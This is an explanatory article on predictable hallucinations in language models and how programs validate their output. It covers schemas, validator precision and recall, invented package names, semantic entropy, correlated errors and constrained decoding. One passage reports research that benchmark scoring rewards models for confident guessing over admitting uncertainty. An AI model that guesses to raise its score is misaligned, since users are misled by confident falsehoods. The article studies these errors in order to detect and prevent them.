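# Predictable hallucinations in language models and automatic validation of their output

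## What a program can check in a model's output

A large language model produces fluent text whether or not the text is right. Automatic validation uses an ordinary program, called a validator, to accept or reject that text. This is feasible because many errors take regular forms that code can look for. A model asked for code may import a package that no registry lists, or pass a function an argument that the function does not take. A model asked for a record may leave out a field, and one asked for references may attach one paper's authors to another paper's title. Code cannot detect other errors, and much of the work in this field is predicting which errors those will be.

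### Tokens and probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "so long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To generate text, the software around the model picks one piece according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick something other than the most probable piece.

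A language model generates text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match words, but the German title of one of Einstein's papers takes 27 tokens for 12 words. A package name or product code can also span several tokens. The model generates these names and codes the same way as any other text, and it looks nothing up unless a developer has connected it to a search engine or a database.

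### JSON and schemas

Suppose a stationery supplier writes to a company: "In March you bought 12 boxes of A4 paper, product HP-204, at £15.00 a box, £180.00 in all. From January the same order will cost £16.50 a box, £198.00 in all." The accounts department wants a model to record what the company paid in March. A person could read the answer in any wording. An accounting program needs to find the total in the same place, in the same form, every time, so developers ask for a fixed format. The usual choice is JSON, which writes data as named fields with values and has strict rules for quotation marks, commas and brackets:

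```json
{"product": "HP-204", "quantity": 12, "unit_price": 15.00, "total": 180.00}
```

Valid JSON can still have the wrong fields. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that a record must have. One for this record could be:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "product":    {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{3}$"},
   "quantity":   {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
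   "unit_price": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
   "total":      {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}},
 "required": ["product", "quantity", "unit_price", "total"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The pattern requires two capital letters, a hyphen and three digits. The last two lines make every field mandatory and forbid extra ones. A schema can also restrict a field to a fixed list of values, called an enum. In OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, for example, a weather record's temperature unit must be F or C.

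Small departures from the format that a doctor would hardly notice can stop a program. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes tests in which several openly available models turned doctors' notes into JSON. Two of the models consistently wrapped the JSON in a formatting tag, others added helpful remarks around it, and one left several commas out of two responses. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) scores output by whether the receiving software could use it, so a mathematically correct answer counts only if it also parses as JSON and has every required field.

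### Hallucination and other errors

A hallucination is output that presents a fact, name or feature as real when it does not exist or the source does not support it. A syntax error, such as a missing comma, is a different kind of error. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for program code in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. They compare a syntax error to a mistake in grammar because it breaks the internal rules of the language, whereas an invented function contradicts facts about the world, in this case about what a software library contains. In one of their examples, a model asked for a horizontal stem plot called the plotting function with an argument named "use_line_collection". The line was valid Python, but the function had no such argument. Across their tests, between 8.1% and 40% of responses used library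 features that did not exist, though the six models were small or are now old (GPT-4 and Claude 3 among them).

Researchers define hallucination differently, and some count every code error as one. Rates from studies with different definitions cannot be compared. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the user's input. An output can be one without being the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. Someone studying summaries would call that answer a hallucination, but someone studying general knowledge would not.

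Their remedy is to make the reference explicit. An evaluator first states what counts as the truth for the task (a source document, a database, a formal grammar, the state of a web page) and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown, and a false claim makes the output a hallucination. This is the most useful of the definitions for validation, because a validator needs an explicit reference that it can read. It is narrower than the definition above in one respect. If the record of the March purchase included a delivery date that the supplier's letter never mentions, Liu and colleagues would mark the date as unknown, which does not automatically count as a hallucination. The wider definition seems to suit data extraction better, since an accounts department has no use for a date without a source.

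They also distinguish hallucination from bad planning. In their example, an agent (a model that acts through other programs) is given a payment form with two buttons, Confirm and Cancel. If the agent tries to click a Submit button, it has hallucinated. If it represents the page correctly but clicks Cancel, it has made a planning error, which a program that checks whether the button exists won't catch.

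### Five questions

A validator can check an output in five ways, each harder than the last. For each check, the table shows the correct record above with one error added.

| Question | What the check needs | Planted error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | A parser | No comma after "HP-204" | The parser stops |
| Does it fit the schema? | The schema | "quantity": "12" | Parses; the schema check rejects text where an integer belongs |
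| Do the things it names exist? | A registry, here the supplier's catalogue | "product": "HP-240" | Fits the schema; the catalogue has no such product |
| Do its values agree with each other and with the source? | Rules linking the fields, and the source document | "total": 150.00 | The product exists; 12 × 15.00 is 180.00 |
| Is it true and what was asked for? | Knowledge of the world and of the request | "unit_price": 16.50, "total": 198.00 | Passes every other check |

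Each planted error passes all the checks in the rows above its own. Output that passes the parser and the schema check is structurally valid, but its values may still be wrong. A correct value can also fail the schema check, as the quantity "12" does because it is in quotation marks.

The existence check looks up a product in a list of real products. "HP-240" has the right format, two letters and three digits, so only the list can show that the model invented it. The check is only as accurate as its list, so last year's catalogue would pass a product that the supplier has since dropped and reject a new one.

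A program can check whether the values in a record agree with each other and whether they agree with the source. A rule that the total must equal quantity times unit price catches the total of 150.00 without using the letter. If the model had written a quantity of 10 and a total of 150.00, the record would pass that rule, and the program would have to compare it with the letter, where neither figure appears. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of an error that requires comparison with the source. A meeting transcript put the age range of a product's buyers at "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". Such comparison can also reject a correct value that is worded differently from the expected one. The benchmark's exact-match scoring marks "United States" wrong where the reference answer is "American".

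The record with the last planted error parses and fits the schema. HP-204 exists, twelve times 16.50 is 198.00, and every value appears in the supplier's letter. But these are next year's prices, and the accounts department asked what the company paid in March. A reader has to understand both the letter and the request to see the mistake. A program could catch it if it had the company's March bank statement, because the payment would not match. Each further reference that a program can read turns some of these errors into failures of agreement, but the question of truth never disappears. If the supplier had miscounted the boxes, for example, a faithful copy of the letter would be false.

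Measured results get worse in the same order. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models passages of text, questions and schemas. On the text records, parse failures stayed below 2% for 19 of the models, and the median model met the schema 97.5% of the time. Wrong values were much more common, and even the best model got 17% of individual values wrong by exact match. The gap between valid and correct output can be far wider when the task calls for a decision. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that turn a customer's request into an order. With a schema enforced, the strongest model and Gemma-2-2B, a very small one, both produced a valid record every time, but the strongest model got the order right 81.3% of the time and Gemma-2-2B 2.0%.

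### Measuring a validator

A validator can fail by missing an error or by flagging a correct output. Take 1,000 records, of which 100 are wrong, and an invented validator with these results:

| | Record is wrong | Record is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Validator accepts it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the validator flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and here a rate of 5% still means that more than a third of the flags are false alarms. (Precision also drops as errors become rarer, even when the validator itself stays the same.)

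Real tools can do worse than this invented one. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Pyright, a static analysis tool, which checks code for errors without running it, on programs that GPT-4 wrote for 1,000 data-science problems. They measured a detection rate of 62% and a precision of 50%, meaning that half of Pyright's flags were on programs that worked.

These figures mean little without a definition of a real error. A parser detects all broken JSON, more or less by definition, but a structural check can miss nearly all wrong content. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's text records met the schema, while only 48.6% matched the reference answer in every value. A schema check therefore flagged about 3 records in 10,000 when roughly half contained a mismatch, a detection rate of about 0.06%. Exact-match scoring is harsh, as the "American" example shows, but even if nine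 in ten of the mismatches were harmless, the detection rate would stay below 1%.

### Prevention and detection

A validator detects errors in a finished output, but developers can also prevent some errors during generation. In constrained decoding, software blocks at each step the tokens that would break a schema or a grammar, which is a set of formal rules that defines which strings are valid. If the schema requires the quantity to be a number, for example, the model cannot produce a record with "quantity": "12", because the quotation marks make the value a string.

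Prevention suits the parsing and schema questions, and also existence when the list of real names is short enough to write into the schema. The stationery schema could replace its pattern with an enum of every code in the catalogue, which would make "HP-240" impossible. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values in a schema, which may be enough for a stationer's catalogue but is far too few for a large public package registry. Prevention mostly can't ensure agreement, because JSON Schema can't require that a total equal quantity times unit price. Google's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for its Gemini models, says the JSON will be syntactically correct but the values may still be wrong, and tells developers to validate them in their own code.

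Developers still need a parser when they use measures to prevent malformed output, because a response can hit its length limit and break off mid-record, or the model can refuse the request on safety grounds. OpenAI tells developers to handle both cases.

To detect errors, a program can check the complete output against anything it can read, including databases and the source document. When it rejects a record, the developer has to decide what to do next. Asking the model again fixes only some errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) observes that retries after a parser failure help with invalid JSON but do not repair a wrong answer in a valid record. The parser accepts such a record, so no retry takes place.

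Miranda-Pena and colleagues built grammars from the documentation of Python libraries and used them both to check finished code and to constrain code as a model generated it. One model had invented the argument "use_line_collection" for a stem plot. Under the constraint, it passed only arguments that the function accepts, but its code still did not set the orientation, although the user had asked for a horizontal plot.

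## Why models repeat the same errors

A developer has to write a validator before seeing the outputs it will check, so automatic validation depends on errors being predictable. Errors can be predictable in three ways. A developer may know the type of error in advance, for example that some generated programs will import packages that do not exist. The exact wrong string, such as a particular invented package name, may recur whenever someone runs the same prompt. Or a developer may be able to tell before running a prompt that the answer will be wrong.

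Evidence that a prompt reliably triggers an error is not evidence that the model will repeat the same wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but in ten runs the model always answered 2 or 3. They also asked the model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. One could have predicted that the model would get the birthday wrong, but not which date it would give.

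A developer who knows only the type of error to expect can still check every name in the model's output against a registry. A list of known bad names helps only if the model repeats those names, and a prompt filter helps only if the developer can recognise risky prompts.

Some prompts are easy to recognise as risky because they already contain the error. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a non-existent package that the prompt presents as available on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Of 17 models tested, 16 answered as if the package were real, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a set of options and a security tip. Other triggers are much weaker. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five recent models on prompts written by a language model and on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow.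 Between 4.8% and 5.4% of the packages named in answers to the model-written prompts did not exist, compared with 2.3% to 3.1% for the Stack Overflow questions. The rate roughly doubles, but about 95% or more of the names are real in both cases, so the source of a prompt does little to predict which answers will be wrong.

### How often invented package names return

Much of the evidence on repetition comes from *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), which appeared at USENIX Security 2025. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 openly available ones. Half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and half were programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of widely used packages. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript and two wrote only Python, which made 30 tests of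 19,200 code samples each, or 576,000 samples in all.

Code does not always show which packages it needs, because the name in an import line can differ from the name in the registry. The researchers therefore took names from any install commands in the output, asked the model which packages its code required, and asked it separately which packages the original task required. They compared the answers with lists of all packages on npm and on PyPI, the main Python registry. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the list. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones, and even the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of its names. (Churilov's five models, one of them open, all fall between 3.6% and 5.0%.)

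These rates make the type of error predictable, but not whether a particular name will recur, since the invented names included 205,474 different ones. To test for repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times, using four of the models and only Python. About 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs, about 39% in none, and the remaining 18% in some but not all.

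Names with a moderate chance of appearing in each run would not produce that split. A name that appears in half of all runs has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of appearing in all ten. For even odds of appearing in all ten, a name needs a probability of about 93% in each run. So for many of these prompts the model assigned nearly all its probability to answers containing one nonexistent name, while for many others the name had a low probability and appeared largely by chance.

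The experiment started with a sample of errors that had already happened, which was much more likely to include a name that a model produces in nearly every run than one it produces once in a hundred runs. The 43% therefore describes the errors that users come across, and would be lower across all the names a model could invent.

Persistent names also recur when the software picks tokens differently. In greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes chance. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the models it tested invented, on average, 24.7% of package names with ordinary sampling and 19.3% with greedy decoding. Chance thus accounts for perhaps a fifth of the errors in those tests. Spracklen and colleagues tried discarding improbable tokens and saw the rate rise slightly. A very high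 temperature adds errors (GPT-3.5 reached 31.8% at its maximum setting), but lowering the temperature cannot remove a name that is already the most probable answer.

Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models, even though the models included several versions from the same families, presumably with similar training data. This percentage counts each name once, however often it appeared, so it is a poor measure of how many of a user's errors other models would share. But a list of bad names compiled from one model would miss most of the names that another model invents.

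### Naming conventions and misleading text

Package names follow conventions, and a model can extend a convention to packages that nobody has written. Packages for the Go programming language, for instance, often have github.com addresses. Models tested in *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reproduced that pattern, but more than half of the github.com addresses they generated were invented. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was asked for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. It listed real packages such as cffi and iris alongside ecmwfr and pyeawr, which do not exist in Python. The prefix "py" is common in Python package names, and ecmwfr is a real package for the language R.

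Confusion between languages explains only a minority of invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages, and that eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Only 0.17% were packages that had been removed from PyPI, though the researchers had expected many. Most of the names were not misspellings either, since only 13.4% were within two single-character changes of a real package name and nearly half needed six or more.

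Another possible cause is that the training text contains the wrong name. For example, a Python program that reads YAML files has the line "import yaml", but the package to install is PyYAML. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts that use such informal names lead several models to make the same error, because AI companies collect much the same public text.

If the wrong names come from shared text, many models should make the same errors, whereas a naming convention allows many names, so different models can produce different ones. The 81% figure therefore suggests that most distinct wrong names come from conventions, at least for the models of 2024.

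Misleading training text could still account for many of the invented names that models share, but so could a naming convention strong enough to lead different models to the same name, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which. Either could explain the largest overlap Churilov found, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of the 1,005 invented names that at least one of them produced. The npm name @ember/service fits both explanations. It follows the usual pattern for packages published by an organisation, and it is also the name of a real module, but one that comes only as part of the main Ember package.

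### Facts that appear once in training

Conventions and misleading text help to explain which name a model produces, but not why it produces a name at all when it has little information. Kalai and colleagues explain this statistically, starting with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to match the frequencies in a large body of text.

They compare generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can serve as such a judge: a program marks a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. If the training text contains no errors, then

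$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the judge does no better than chance, err_iiv is 1/2, and nearly everything the model generates on the subject is wrong.

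Birthdays have no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that its training text lacks. The share of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much is missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample of text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 repeat the birthdays of famous people, and each of the other 200 is the only mention of someone's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The chance that the next such statement concerns a person not yet in the sample is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A model that guesses a date for such a person will be wrong 364 times in 365, which gives an error rate of 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

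The theorem for such arbitrary facts adds allowances for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the once-seen share, |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a once-seen share of 20%, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only 1,000 examples the third term alone is greater than 1, and the bound is empty.

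Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between once-seen facts and hallucination in very simple models trained on rows of film data (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year). As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data from 0 to 100%, the share of false rows in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows false rows to rise more slowly than once-seen facts when miscalibration also grows, as it did here. Repeating some training examples, which deliberately made the model less well calibrated, cut hallucination by up to 40%.

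The bound applies only to the number of errors, so it is the same for a model that always gives a person the same wrong birthday and for one that gives a new wrong date every time. In the film experiment, the way the models built a row determined what kind of errors they made. Each item depended only on the one before it, so the year depended only on the genre, and a film could end up with the year of any other film in its genre. For a model to repeat the same error, one wrong answer also has to be far more probable than the rest. A birthday could be any of 365 dates, all about equally likely, which is probably why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different ones. By contrast, a task description combined with a naming convention may leave only one obvious package name.

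Some of the findings on packages fit the idea that models err most on what is rare in their training data. All 16 models in the tests by Spracklen and colleagues invented more package names for topics that had become popular in the past year, by about 10% on average. The models that kept to a small set of well-known packages had the lowest hallucination rates. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Pradel says hallucinations are much more likely with companies' private code because public models were not trained on it. The theorem does not give a rate for package names, though, because they are not arbitrary in the way birthdays are.

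The theory also assumes clean training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. By that definition, a wrong package name in a tutorial is a fact, and a model that repeats it has not hallucinated. Errors copied from misleading text are therefore additional to those the bound describes.

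Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know" but often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way models are usually scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, and any less certain guess scores below zero on average. They do not regard hallucination as inevitable, since a system that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

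### Detecting errors by disagreement

When a model's wrong answers vary, as the birthdays did, a program can detect them without knowing the right answer by running the same prompt several times and measuring how much the answers differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version of this method. The program samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing, using a language model to check whether two answers imply each other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*. In the simplest variant, *p* is a group's share of the answers.

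*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives four example answers to the question "What is the capital of Canada?", shown in the first row below. The answers are all worded differently but fall into three groups by meaning, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04. The other rows are invented for comparison.

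| Sampled answers | Shares by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver", "The answer is Toronto" | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Ottawa three times, Toronto once | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Ottawa four times, in different words | 1 | 0 |
| Toronto four times, in different words | 1 | 0 |

A program that flags any entropy above 0.5 catches the first case. It also flags the second, which is a false alarm if the user received the answer "Ottawa". The last two rows get the same score although one answer is right and the other wrong. Lowering the threshold does not separate them, because a persistent error produces no disagreement between answers.

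Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They did not claim that it catches consistent errors learned from training data. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The models were Llama 2 and others of its generation, and inconsistent answers made up a large part of their mistakes.

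The share of errors that vary between samples seems to shrink as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original. In two model families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop is partly a matter of definition, since self-consistent errors are those that don't vary. Scores fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors.

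High agreement among a model's answers can be a poor sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which students gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models graduate-level science questions with four options and sampled 50 answers to each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. A program that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would have let all those errors through. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often, yet its majority answers were slightly more accurate overall (52% against 48%). Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. These models are from 2025 and the questions were hard for them, so the 48% error rate does not necessarily apply to current models.

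Asking a model whether its answer is valid can work better than repeating the original question. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models package names they had generated earlier and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models distinguished real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. This agrees with the premise of Kalai and colleagues that judging a statement is easier than generating a valid one. Looking the name up is still much more reliable than asking the model.

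### Wrong answers that several models share

A second model might help detect self-consistent errors, which the first model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also trained small classifiers to predict errors from a model's internal activations. Adding a classifier that used a second model's activations raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

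The results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) look much less favourable. The study compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. The two studies are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. Multiple choice also limits the possible wrong answers, while a model that invents a package name can choose from a practically unlimited number of strings.

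Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Two such models will agree in 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of cases even if they have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this with a stricter baseline, using all the other models to estimate how often a pair's wrong answers to the same question would coincide. However, tempting options cannot fully explain the results by Kim and colleagues, because agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

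When models make the same error, a majority vote confirms it, whether the cause is a tempting wrong option or a flaw the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a program that only counts votes cannot identify which one.

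## How constrained decoding guarantees valid structure

Neither repeated sampling nor a vote among models reliably catches an error that the models make consistently. Constrained decoding can prevent such an error if it is structural, even if the model would otherwise make it in 99% of runs. Software called a grammar engine decides which tokens to block.

### From a schema to permitted tokens

Take a shorter version of the stationery record, with two fields and no spaces. The product must be HP-204 or HP-310, and the quantity must be a whole number of at least 1. An engine first translates the schema into a grammar. For a record this simple, a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) is enough:

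```
\{"product":"HP-(204|310)","quantity":[1-9][0-9]*\}
```

The vertical bar means "or", and `[1-9][0-9]*` means a digit from 1 to 9 followed by any number of further digits. The backslashes mark the braces as ordinary characters.

The engine then compiles the expression into a finite automaton, which has a set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and character. When the automaton is in an accepting state, the text so far is complete. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. The engine permits a token if the automaton can read all its characters from the current state and end in a live state.

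Suppose the model's whole vocabulary is eleven tokens: `{"product":"`, `HP-`, `204`, `240`, `310`, `12`, `"`, `,"quantity":`, `}`, `Sure` and the end-of-response token. Between tokens, the automaton can be in eight states:

| State | Text so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | `{"product":"` |
| 1 | `{"product":"` | `HP-` |
| 2 | `{"product":"HP-` | `204`, `310` |
| 3 | A complete product code added | `"` |
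| 4 | The closing quotation mark added | `,"quantity":` |
| 5 | `,"quantity":` added | `12`, `204`, `240`, `310` |
| 6 | One or more digits added | `12`, `204`, `240`, `310`, `}` |
| 7 | `}` added | End of response |

At each step the model gives every token *v* a probability *p*(*v*), as usual. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the engine replaces these probabilities with

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)} & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

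Blocked tokens get zero, and dividing by the total makes the others add up to 1 again. In practice, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) explain in *XGrammar*, engines set the raw scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before the software converts scores into probabilities, which has the same effect. With invented probabilities, two of the steps could look like this:

| Token | State 2: model | State 2: after blocking | State 5: model | State 5: after blocking |
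|---|---|---|---|---|
| `204` | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| `240` | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| `310` | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| `12` | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `"` | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All others | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

In state 2 the engine blocks the most probable token, `240`, because it would produce the nonexistent product HP-240. The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.36, so the probability of `204` rises to 0.30/0.36 = 0.83. In state 5 the engine blocks the quotation mark, and the probability of `12` rises to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The software samples one token from the new probabilities, the automaton moves to its next state, and this repeats. If the software picks `204`, `12` and then the closing brace, the output is `{"product":"HP-204","quantity":12}` and only the end token remains.

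State 5 also permits `240`, because 240 is a valid quantity under the schema. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) asked GPT-2 for Noam Chomsky's year of birth and permitted only years beginning with 19. The model answered 1952, which is valid but wrong, because Chomsky was born in 1928. Rescaling at each step can also distort the probabilities of whole outputs.

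### Nested data needs a stack

A finite automaton has no memory except its current state. That is enough when the schema limits how deeply the data can nest, but not when the data can nest to any depth. A nested list such as `[[[7]]]` needs as many closing brackets as opening ones. There are eleven possible counts of opening brackets from 0 to 10, so an automaton with ten states must reach the same state for at least two of them. It then accepts the same closing brackets for both counts, which is wrong for at least one of them. Adding states only increases the depth at which this error occurs.

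A context-free grammar can describe such data because its rules can refer to themselves. Nested lists of numbers need two rules, besides the definition of a number:

```
value → number | list
list  → "[" value ("," value)* "]"
```

To follow these rules, an engine uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. Items can be added or removed only at the top of the stack. Each opening bracket adds an item that records where to resume in the outer list, and each closing bracket removes one. After `[[7` the stack has two items, so the engine permits another digit, a comma or a closing bracket, but not the end token. After `[[7]]` the stack is empty and the engine permits only the end token.

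Schemas can be recursive too. OpenAI gives an example for user interfaces, in which every component can contain further components of the same kind.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

The units of a grammar, such as keywords, names and brackets, often don't line up with the model's tokens. Willard and Louf use the Python line `def foo(): pass`, which a model might generate as "d", "ef", " f", "oo(", "):", a space and "pass". After three tokens the text is `def f`. An ordinary parser is designed for finished text, so it would treat "f" as the function's complete name. But the name may continue, and the next token, "oo(", finishes it and opens the argument list. The engine has to permit "oo(" here and block "):", which would close a bracket that was never opened.

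A constrained decoding engine has to track every way the unfinished text could continue and check tokens character by character. XGrammar checks them byte by byte, because a token can contain only some of the bytes of a character, such as an emoji.

### Working out the permitted tokens quickly

The vocabulary of Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and checking all of them at every step is slow. Dong and colleagues measured 65.8 milliseconds per step for a simple pushdown automaton, about ten times as long as the model needed per token in their serving tests. Engines save time by doing some of this work in advance, and the amount varies by engine.

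Outlines, the library accompanying the paper by Willard and Louf, does nearly all of this work in advance. For each state of a finite automaton, it goes through the vocabulary and stores the permitted tokens, so that generation needs only a lookup. This causes a delay whenever someone uses a new schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured its median compilation times at about 3.5 to 8 seconds on five collections of schemas. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, reports average times of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds for Outlines and 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar.

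A stack can grow without limit, so no engine can store the permitted tokens for every possible stack. The top of the stack is enough to decide whether most tokens are valid, so XGrammar decides those in advance and checks the rest during generation. When a model has just written `[12`, for example, the token `3` is valid and the token `q` is not, whatever surrounds the list. But the token `]}` closes both the list and whatever surrounds it, so it is valid only if the list is inside an object, and the engine has to look further down the stack. With Llama 3.1 and a general JSON grammar, 1,134 tokens needed this check. Ruling out tokens that could never follow the current rule cut the number to 120.

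Together with other improvements, this reduced the time per step from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds. XGrammar also runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. In a test with one request at a time, each token took 6.3 milliseconds with a JSON schema and 6.2 without. *XGrammar-2* (2026) presents a newer engine designed for agents.

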